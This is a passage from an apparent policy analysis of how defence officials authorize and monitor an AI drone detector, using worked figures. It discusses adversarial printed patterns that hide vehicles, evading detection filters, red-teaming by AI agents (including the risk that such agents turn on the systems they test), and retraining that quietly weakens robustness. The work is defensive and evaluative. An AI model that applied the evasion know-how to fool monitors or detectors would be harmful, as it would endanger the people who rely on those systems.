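If none of the 20 vehicles carry the pattern, the drone is expected to miss 20 × 0.10 = 2. If 10 carry it, the expected number of misses is 10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.65 = 7.5. The test covered only 60 vehicles, and the 95% interval for the detection rate on vehicles with the pattern is 0.24 to 0.48, so the expected number in this case could be anywhere from about 6.2 to 8.6. If all 20 carry the pattern, the drone is expected to miss 13.

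How much this matters depends on what the commander wants to know. A drone that misses an average of 7.5 of 20 vehicles still draws boxes around 12 or 13, so a commander who asks whether a convoy is on the move will get the right answer. The drone is less reliable for checking that a road is empty, because it would miss a single ordinary truck 10% of the time and a single patterned truck 65% of the time.

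An empty screen is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a patrol leader thinks there is a 30% chance that one truck is waiting on a stretch of road, and the drone draws no box there. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that a truck is there after all is

0.30(1 − r) / [0.30(1 − r) + 0.70],

where r is the detection rate for that truck. With r = 0.90 the chance falls to 4%, but with r = 0.35 it falls only to 22%. A leader who knows just the clean figure would believe the road to be about five times safer than it is.

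### A cueing aid and a weapon

The unit uses the detector as a cueing aid, which draws an analyst's attention to parts of the video. How much this human check helps depends on what the analyst checks. An analyst who looks only at the boxes can throw out false alarms but will miss the 7.5 vehicles without boxes. An analyst who watches the whole picture and spots 80% of what the detector missed would reduce the number of missed vehicles from 7.5 to 1.5. If the boxes made the analyst less attentive, so that he or she spotted only 30%, the analyst would still miss more than five vehicles.

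The official should therefore ask for a test of the analyst and the detector together. If the human check requires someone to watch all the video anyway, the detector saves less work than the program probably promised.

The decision is different for a system that selects targets, because a false detection is more serious than a missed truck. A weapon might strike a farm building or a bus as a result. The attack test provides no information about false detections, since the pattern was only on real vehicles. No one tested whether an enemy could make the detector draw a box where there is no vehicle. The detector also doesn't distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, so even a correct box doesn't justify firing.

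An official could reasonably use the same evidence to authorize the detector for cueing and refuse it for targeting. The test measured misses, the error that matters for cueing, and a watchful operator can catch many of them. Nobody has measured the worst error for targeting, and there may be no one to catch it.

### Writing the condition

For the drone, the sensible decision is an authority to operate with conditions. The main one might read as follows:

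> This authorization covers only the detector version whose hash appears in the package. The unit may use the detector to draw an operator's attention to parts of the video. While the unit relies on the video, an operator will watch the whole picture. Nobody may report a road as clear on the grounds that the detector drew no boxes. The program manager will keep the detector's output separate from any weapon. Before the first flight, operators and supported commanders will be told that the detector found 21 of 60 patterned vehicles in the test. By 30 June 2027 the program manager will send me the results of a second attack test, run by a team I have approved, using new designs on at least 60 vehicles. If the results are late, or the detector finds fewer than 15 of 60, the unit will switch the detector off until I decide otherwise.

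An inspector could check nearly every sentence of this authorization by visiting the unit or reading its records. "Operators should exercise caution" would be easier to agree on, but an inspector couldn't check it. The penalty of switching off the detector doesn't end the mission, because the unit still has ordinary video. The official approves the test team because a program that could lose its detector over a bad result would be tempted to hire weak attackers. The threshold of 15 is a judgment about this mission, and another official might set it higher.

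### What CSET found about the people who decide

The example so far assumes that the official wants the test result and understands it. Carroll's August 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives reasons to doubt that this is typical. Carroll, a Space Force major, supplements documents and practitioners' accounts with a hypothetical case in which a manager at the Defense Innovation Unit tries to field a commercial drone swarm that uses AI.

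Carroll found no benchmarks for how long authorizations take. The closest substitute is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey, in which 20 projects took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal. Carroll concludes that first-time applicants probably lose most of their time in the early steps, before anyone assesses the system, but presents this breakdown of the time as illustrative. Without baseline data, nobody can say how much an attack test would add to the usual wait.

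There is no central directory of authorizing officials, and the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen. Programs use personal contacts to find one with both the authority and the time, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping". Carroll thinks this gives programs an incentive to look for officials who seem to want less documentation or to assess risk less strictly. Programs also have an innocent reason to shop around, because some officials have long backlogs. But a program whose detector scored 0.35 would also have a reason to avoid officials known to ask about evasion.

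Carroll also doubts that assessors know enough about AI. Judging a model's training data and decision boundaries takes skills unrelated to completing an authorization package. In the hypothetical case, the assessor has a week or two, has never dealt with an AI system, and asks for documents that can't exist for a learned model. An invented case can't show how often this happens, and Carroll's real examples involve older technology, such as cloud systems for which assessors request physical hardware documents. But if assessors struggle with cloud systems, they are unlikely to do better with a vision model.

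### Whether automated red teams would test the model

Carroll proposes using AI agents to make up for scarce expertise. Once a system met a short list of critical controls, the program would stop treating the remaining controls as a checklist. Instead, the agents would attack the system continuously, from development through operations, and report their findings. Programs would pay for this with a fixed percentage of their budgets or a separate line in their cost estimates. Carroll rates the proposal as hard to carry out and warns that people may trust the agents too readily and that the agents could turn against the systems they test.

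The phrase "AI red team" can mislead because DARPA's SABER program uses it for a team that attacks AI, while Carroll uses it for a team of AI agents that attacks whatever targets it is given. In the hypothetical case, the agents help the manager rank a backlog of cybersecurity problems and check whether a newly found flaw in a cloud service threatens the swarm. None of them tries to fool the swarm's models, so they could attack the drone's ground station for a year without discovering that a printed pattern hides trucks.

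AI agents could do much of the red team's work. An agent with the detector's weights could try thousands of patterns on stored video, far more than a human team could design, and report which ones lower the detector's scores most. This would help with the search for the worst case, since testing one pattern reveals so little about it. But an agent can't print a panel, bolt it to a truck and fly a drone over it in bad light, so people would still have to test the most effective patterns on a range. A program that adopts Carroll's proposal should include both the agent's search and the range tests in the red team's instructions.

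### Whether one mission's acceptance covers another

Carroll also wants authorizations to carry over from one organization to another, which officials call reciprocity. At present the second organization often starts the process again. In the hypothetical case, an Army official turns down an Air Force package partly because of its format and assessment methods. Under Carroll's proposal, a system in a defined class that met the critical controls could go to every service once any one official had authorized it. A "no list" would exempt systems such as nuclear command networks and nuclear submarines, and officials would have to argue for each addition.

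This is a compromise. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended dropping all compliance checks before authorization and making vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll objects that a fine can't repair compromised data or a lost mission.

The presumption makes good sense for the software that hosts a model. The drone's encryption, for example, works the same way for the Army as for the Air Force. The evidence about the detector can also be reused, including its hash, its training history and the count of 21 in 60. The acceptance of risk does not carry over in the same way, because the official accepted a particular consequence. In the first unit, an operator watches the whole picture and nobody relies on the boxes alone to clear a road. Suppose a second unit has no spare operator, wants the drone specifically to clear roads, and faces an enemy who has put the pattern on every truck.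 The same detector would then miss 13 vehicles in 20, with nobody watching for them. A third unit that counts vehicles in its own depot could safely drop most of the conditions.

DoD's current guidance for AI systems is to review the documents and test results against the new use case before relying on another organization's authorization. Under DoDI 8510.01, however, the receiving organization may not refuse to deploy a system if the department's Information Security Risk Management Committee accepts a risk on behalf of the whole enterprise.

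Carroll relies on continuous red teams to notice when a new setting changes the risk. They might notice a new network connection, but not that nobody is watching the screen. A safer version of the proposal would attach conditions to the authorization. A unit that met them could field the drone at once, while any other unit would need approval from its own authorizing official.

### The case for speed

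Delay can also lead to deaths. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who firmly believed that civilians had died because of software while critical fixes awaited authorization. This is one person's belief, but the mechanism is plausible, and the drone's detection figures support it. A patrol with the flawed detector learns of 12 or 13 of the 20 vehicles, while a patrol with no drone gets no warning of any.

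Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the argument most forcefully on 12 January 2026. According to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, the department now treats barriers in authorizations, testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Hegseth also said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", but he didn't explain what he meant by alignment. A new team may waive requirements not set by statute and take other obstacles to the deputy secretary. The department's AI office was to set measures of how fast its leading projects deploy AI and report on them monthly.

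Congress has also acted to speed up authorizations. According to Carroll, section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 set mandatory timelines, allowed appeals against delay, and required written justification when a decision is late. Carroll sees this as a correction, because officials have been held accountable for breaches but not for the harm caused by delay.

The argument is strong against delay that produces nothing, such as months spent looking for a portal password, but weaker against delay for testing. A patrol without a drone knows that it hasn't seen the road, whereas a patrol with an untested detector may believe the road is empty. A flawed detector is better than nothing only if its users know about the flaw, and they can't know until someone has measured it.

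The official can authorize the drone with restrictions rather than approve it in full at once or wait for a perfect detector. If the attack test were still two months away, the official could authorize the drone now with the detector switched off or limited to cueing, so that the unit would have its camera in the meantime, and lift the restrictions when the results came in.

The security plan, not a statute, would require the drone's attack test, so the waiver team could remove that requirement. Removing it would save time but would not change how many trucks the detector misses. An official who loses the test this way should write in the decision document that nobody has measured the detector's resistance to evasion. That takes courage when Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official article about the speech, describes "eliminating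 naysayers" as one of the keys to advancing AI. But Hegseth also said that the department would judge models on whether they are factually accurate, and an official could fairly cite that when asking for the test.

### What officials have examined in practice

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) platform combines data from many military systems into one picture for commanders. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the authorizing official for the prototype, signed a memo criticizing its security. Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quoted the memo's finding of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" and its criticism of "a rush to get capabilities into the system". According to a passage of the memo that Stone quoted for Reuters, the Army could not control who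 saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Chiulli wanted the prototype treated as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting access without detection.

Anduril, the lead contractor, called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the problems (Collins, 2025). The memo is an internal document that journalists obtained, so outsiders can't check either side's account against the evidence.

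The memo shows that an official can put a blunt judgment in writing while a prominent program is moving fast. But the deficiencies these reporters quoted all concern access, logging and software, and an assessor could find all of them without running a model. That was probably the right place to start, because it is too early to worry about printed patterns when nobody can tell who is on a system.

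By the summer of 2026 the Army had expanded NGC2 to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, including some for drone operations, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment, and that Army Cyber Command had assessed the platform's cyber defenses over the previous year. During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and quarantined it automatically. These measures address much of Chiulli's memo. The article lists inaccurate AI outputs among the things that could kill soldiers, but it doesn't mention tests that deliberately try to cause them. The Army may run such tests without telling reporters, or the "technical reviews" may include them.

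In 2018 the Air Force software unit Kessel Run obtained a continuous authorization. Carroll explains that in this kind of authorization, the official approves the process that produces the software instead of each version. For a learned model, the value of such an approval depends on whether the process includes testing the model by attacking it. Otherwise, every detector it produces will be authorized without that test.

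GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models, is much larger. In the January speech, Hegseth said Google's Gemini was going to about three million users, xAI's Grok would join it within the month, and leading models would soon be on every classified and unclassified network. He did not say what an authorizing official had examined first. The department's own checklist for AI projects, the CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, has organizations ask who their authorizing official is, whether they can respond to "AI-specific security incidents", and whether they run stress tests of their defenses. An organization could answer all of these well without knowing how often an attacker can fool its model. That figure should be in the authorization package, but Carroll found that the government restricts access to packages so tightly that other authorizing officials sometimes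 don't know a reusable one exists.

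## Keeping the authorization valid after retraining and new attacks

The drone's authorization is based on how one version of the detector performed against one set of disguises. While the drone is in service, the contractor will retrain the detector and the enemy will try new patterns. Either change may require the authorizing official to decide again whether to authorize the drone, but someone has to notice the change and report it first.

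### What triggers a new decision

A program that adds a model to an authorized system typically doesn't need a new authorization. DoD requires the cybersecurity team to check, under its Assess Only guidance, that the model won't bring unacceptable risk. If the system's risk posture has changed, it should get a new authorization, and the authorizing official makes the final decision. DoD sets no threshold for how large the change must be, and it doesn't specify whether a retrained detector counts as an added model. A program should assume that it does, because retraining can change every weight in the model.

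DoD wants programs to define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into use, and to decide when a model stops learning. If the detector kept learning from each flight, its weights would soon differ from those the official approved. The contractor instead delivers finished versions, so each one can have its own test results and hash.

Risk can also rise when nothing in the system has changed. Suppose the enemy recovers a crashed drone and uses the detector's weights to design a pattern that fools it more reliably. The detector file still matches its hash, and nobody has submitted a change request. U.S. Cyber Command sends system owners alerts about flaws in ordinary software, but it is unlikely to send one about this detector.

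The official can name events that would reopen the authorization decision. For the drone, these could include the loss of an aircraft, a patrol encountering vehicles on a road where the detector marked none, and a published attack on a similar detector.

### An update that passes its release test

Suppose the contractor retrains the detector on more pictures of ordinary vehicles. On the clean test images, the new version finds 930 of 1,000 vehicles, up from 900, so the clean rate rises from 0.90 to 0.93. Of the 60 vehicles with the printed pattern, it finds 12, down from 21, so the patterned rate falls from 0.35 to 0.20. (These numbers are invented too.)

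The contractor's release test uses only clean images and approves any version for which

R_new ≥ R_old.

The new detector is easier to fool than the old one, but it passes because 0.93 is above the 0.90 minimum. The program tests the change, records the new hash, runs a vulnerability scan that finds no problems, and documents all of this accurately.

The new version isn't worse for every unit. Among N vehicles, of which M carry the pattern, it misses fewer than the old one when

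0.03(N − M) > 0.15M,

which means when fewer than one vehicle in six carries the pattern. For a road with 20 vehicles, the average numbers missed are:

| Vehicles with the pattern | Old detector misses | New detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 16.0 |

A unit should take the update if its enemy rarely uses the pattern, but not if the enemy uses it on every truck. The official therefore can't make that choice from the figure for clean inputs alone.

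The drop from 21 to 12 is also less certain than it looks. If the two results came from separate sets of 60 vehicles, two equally good detectors would differ by at least this much about one time in 15. A better method is to save the video from the first attack test, run both versions on it, and compare the results vehicle by vehicle. If the new version missed nine vehicles that the old one found, and found none that the old one missed, the probability of a split at least this uneven between two equally good detectors would be about 0.4%.

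This replay needs no aircraft or range, so a program could do it for every release. It can reveal a decline, but a good score proves little, because the testers designed the pattern for the old weights and an enemy with the new weights could design another. The program should also compare each release with the version the official approved, rather than with the previous release. Five updates that each lost three percentage points would take the patterned rate from 0.35 to 0.20, but each loss would be only about two of 60 trucks, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

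### Who would notice

Several people handle the update, but most of them never see a patterned truck.

| Who | What they normally see | Would they notice the drop? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's data scientists | Results on clean images | Only if they also test on patterned vehicles |
| People who approve changes under CM-3 | A change request and its test results | Only if the contractor reports the drop |
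| Cybersecurity team | Scans, hashes, supplier documents | No |
| Operator | Live video with boxes | Perhaps, after enough missed trucks |
| Control assessor | The controls, in reviews at least once a year | Only if the security plan requires an attack test |
| Authorizing official | What the others send | Only if one of them reports it |

The control CM-4 requires the organization to analyze a change's effect on security before making it, which could lead the people who approve changes to consider whether a retrained model still resists attack. In its January 2026 draft for predictive AI, NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behavior. The draft extends the analysis to that behavior and marks CM-4 as relevant to evasion. CM-4 is in NIST's moderate baseline, so the drone's plan very likely contains it already. But the new wording is only discussion,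 so CM-4 allows evasion testing without requiring it, and an engineer could meet the control by writing that accuracy has improved.

Under its conditions, the drone's authorization covers only the version whose hash is in the package, so the program can't field the update without going back to the official. The unit must also switch off the detector if it finds fewer than 15 of 60 vehicles in a second attack test, due in June 2027. The new version's 12 would be below that threshold, but the condition applies only to that test, and the update might arrive in March. The official should add a condition that every request to field a new version include a replay of the patterned video.

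If a bad version is deployed anyway, the unit needs to be able to restore the previous one. DoD lists control CM-2(3), which requires keeping previous configurations, for deployed models. The authorization still covers the old detector, so the unit could reinstall it the same day.

### What the monitoring controls cover

DoD lists only five controls for the monitoring phase. The table gives their main demands from NIST's catalogue and grades them for evasion.

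| Control | DoD marks it for | What it demands | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-7, continuous monitoring | Host and model | Track metrics the organization chooses, at intervals it chooses | Allows testing |
| CA-7(3), trend analyses | Host only | Use data to decide whether controls or monitoring need to change | None |
| CA-7(4), risk monitoring | Model only | Monitor effectiveness, compliance and changes | Allows testing |
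| IR-5, incident monitoring | Model only | Track and document incidents | None |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Host and model | Scan for known flaws | Protects access |

CA-7 (continuous monitoring) is the most useful control because a program can choose the detection rate for patterned vehicles as a metric and measure it at each release. It can also choose the number of failed logins as a metric. DoD expects that its AI office and system owners will still have to set standards for how often to check a model's performance and how low it may fall. The mark for CA-7(3) (trend analyses) is odd because a trend in the detector's results would reveal a slow decline. IR-5 (incident monitoring) is useful only if someone recognizes a missed truck as an incident.

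NIST's draft text for SI-4(2), on automated tools for real-time analysis, is far more ambitious. The tools would track all interactions with training data and all activity around the deployed model. They would identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, flag activity outside the model's established parameters, and alert the right people. Much of this is achievable on the contractor's servers, where a tool can record, for example, who changed 250 labels.

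The text describes a goal for the drone in flight but no method. It names poisoning and evasion, but the only attack identifier that NIST attaches to the entry is the one for model extraction. DoD omits SI-4(2) from its lists for development, deployment and monitoring, but the control is in NIST's moderate baseline. A program that has it in its plan should state which attacks its tools can recognize, so that nobody assumes they can recognize netting.

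Adversaries can also target the monitoring itself. DoD warns that they may flood an AI system with junk data or make it more expensive to monitor. An enemy could park dozens of cheap decoys along a road to wear out the drone's analyst, who has to check every box.

An official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all, but DoD then requires an exception to policy and a justification in the plan of action and milestones. For a detector that nobody can check in flight, accepting that risk may be more honest than writing a monitoring plan that covers only the onboard computer.

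### Detecting evasion during a flight

The simplest runtime check would be to count the boxes the drone draws, but that count depends on two unknowns: how many vehicles are on the road and what share of them the detector finds. With the old detector, twenty patterned vehicles produce about seven boxes and so do eight ordinary ones, so the log would be the same in both cases.

A filter could instead look for suspicious patterns in the picture. The first problem is false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000 and the drone analyzed one frame a second for four hours, it would raise about 14 false alarms per flight. If one flight in 50 passed a patterned truck, and the filter caught that truck 80% of the time, the unit would get about 900 false alarms for every correct one. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would help, but operators would probably still learn to ignore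 the alarm.

The enemy can also design a pattern that gets past both the filter and the detector. Carlini and Wagner showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) by defeating ten proposed methods for spotting altered images. Those attacks were digital, and a printed pattern that fools both at once is harder to make, so newer filters may do better in the field. There is little public evidence either way for military aircraft. A program that relies on a filter should let its red team attack the filter and the detector together.

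An independent source, like the radar in the study of uncrewed boats, is harder to fool than a second look at the same picture. The drone's nearest equivalent is the operator, who must watch the whole picture. If the operator pressed a key on seeing a vehicle without a box, the program would get a running estimate of the detection rate,

r / [r + s(1 − r)],

where s is the share of missed vehicles that the operator spots. With the new detector, 20 patterned trucks and s = 0.80, the log would show four boxes and about 13 key presses. The estimate would be 0.24, close to the true 0.20 and low enough to alarm anyone. With a less attentive operator who spots only 30%, the estimate would rise to 0.45, so a tired operator makes the detector look better. A disguise that also fools people would not appear in the log at all.

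All this is harder when the radio link fails, because the operator sees nothing and the program has to wait for the recording. If the drone doesn't come back, the recording is lost too, and those may be the flights on which the enemy was most active. The program may learn the truth about a road only days later, from a patrol's report, or never. It should therefore routinely match patrol reports to recorded video, even though patrols visit only some of the roads.

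### Continuous authorization

A continuous authorization covers new software releases without a separate decision on each. To grant one, DoD requires three main competencies, set out in its 2022 memorandum on the subject: continuous monitoring, active cyber defense (responding to attacks as they happen), and a secure software supply chain with approved tools for building and delivering the software.

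None of these safeguards would have stopped the drone's update. Monitoring would have shown the onboard computer working normally, the defenders would have found no intruder, and the supply chain would have delivered the exact file the contractor built. Because nobody would have questioned the new version, it could have reached every aircraft within hours.

But speed also helps the defender. If a new pattern appears in June, a program with a continuous authorization might field a retrained detector that month, while a program without one waits for a signature. It is sensible to build the replay into the automated release process, so that the process holds any version that does worse on patterned vehicles until a person has reviewed it. DoD published criteria for continuous authorization of software programs in May 2024. It has promised criteria for AI systems but had not set them when it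 issued the Tailoring Guide in July 2025.

### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The Department of War wants to extend continuous authorization through the construct it announced in September 2025, although DoDI 8510.01 still governs. The department criticized the old framework for static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments, and this criticism applies to a detector that is tested once and then retrained. The official graphic, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, maps the construct's five phases to the old framework's seven steps.

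| Phase | Steps of the old framework | What happens | Where a test of the detector could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, Categorize, Select | The team chooses functional and security requirements | A required detection rate for disguised vehicles |
| Build | Implement | Engineers build the system and begin sending data to monitoring tools | Replay of patterned video |
| Test | Assess | Validation and stress testing, with penetration tests for high-risk systems | Flights over disguised vehicles |
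| Onboard | Authorize | A cybersecurity service provider reviews the risk and accepts the system for monitoring | Review of the attack results |
| Operations | Monitor | Dashboards and alerts; a watch officer can disconnect a risky system | Operator's log of missed vehicles |

The last column is a suggestion. The announcement, the graphic and the ten principles in DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* don't mention AI or learned models. The principles are automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and authorization, DevSecOps (development that builds in security and operations), cyber survivability, training, shared services and inheritance, operationalization, reciprocity, and cybersecurity assessments. The tenet on assessments calls for "threat-informed testing", which a program could cite when it asks for a test against netting. The tenet on critical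 controls may matter more, because programs will concentrate on whatever the department calls critical, but the published tenets don't name those controls.

The Operations phase suits an office network better than a drone. On an office network, a watch officer who sees an intruder on a dashboard can cut the connection. When a drone's model misses a truck, no alert appears, and disconnecting the ground station wouldn't help the model detect it.

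*Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, a late-2025 article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and cyber professionals, described the policy as a two-page outline and a graphic. The government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan. The specialists AFCEA interviewed mostly liked the direction, but Magdalena LoGrande of Sigma Defense asked whether it was "just a name change". Michael Smith of DigiCert expected the new process to become another checklist, because each control needs a test and a document to prove that someone ran it. Such a checklist might help the detector if it included an attack test.

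In a February 2026 blog post, *What's next for the DoW's New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct?*, the vendor SealingTech still expected final guidance in the coming months. As of early December 2026, the department appears to have published no instruction for implementing the construct. DoD sends weapon programs to the DoW guide for control systems, which still uses the Risk Management Framework for individual systems.

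Some officials already follow its general approach. In GovCIO Media & Research's 2026 article *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Shery Thomas of Navy Installations Command said the hardest part is getting people to stop thinking in three-year approvals. Thomas also wants systems to react to an anomaly by themselves and "lower the temperature" until a person steps in. The drone could similarly mark its boxes as unreliable once the operator has logged several missed vehicles.

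### AI rules in the Accelerated Mission Software instruction

The Accelerated Mission Software instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, has binding rules for AI that writes software and for AI used in the field, and the two sets are easy to confuse. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) concentrated on the first set, as did the Department of War, which put both under the heading "AI in Software Development".

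**AI that writes software.** Developers stay accountable for any code that an AI tool generates. A person must approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and the code goes through the same or similar review and testing as human-written code. Staff may not enter non-public information into generative AI services unless the services are approved and run on the department's own systems. Programs also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These rules would apply if the drone's contractor used a coding assistant to write the code that resizes video frames, but they don't address how the detector behaves.

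For each "AI-enabled capability", organizations must identify the risks of the particular use and the measures needed against them, set measurable performance benchmarks, and verify both before deployment. They must then monitor the benchmarks continuously during operation. Software that uses AI must also check for unintended bias.

The second group probably covers more than coding tools, despite its heading. The duty to check for bias applies to "software using AI", which describes the drone's software better than it describes a program written with a coding assistant. The instruction as a whole also covers embedded systems. It excludes software that the department is still funding as research or a prototype, but applies once that software goes into operational use.

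Even on this reading, the drone's update could pass if the benchmark is 0.90 on clean images, which the new detector exceeds. The instruction has no rule on evasion, poisoning or retraining, so the program has to include the patterned rate in the benchmark. The program would then have a binding duty to verify that rate before deployment and to keep monitoring it. Nobody can measure the rate continuously in flight, but a replay at every release and the operator's log would be a reasonable attempt at monitoring it.

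The instruction also requires software development efforts to run adversarial security tests, continuously or periodically, and to plan periodic independent tests by government teams. The testing covers running applications, so a program could include the detector. For details, the department refers to its cyber testing manual, which doesn't mention evasion by name.

The department also made its software acquisition pathway the preferred way to buy software, because it suits products that change often. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether that pathway can keep up with AI systems, which depend on changing data and evolving models. For the drone, much depends on whether the contract pays for another attack test as well as retraining. If it pays only for retraining, the program will receive new detectors faster than anyone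 can test how easily they are fooled.
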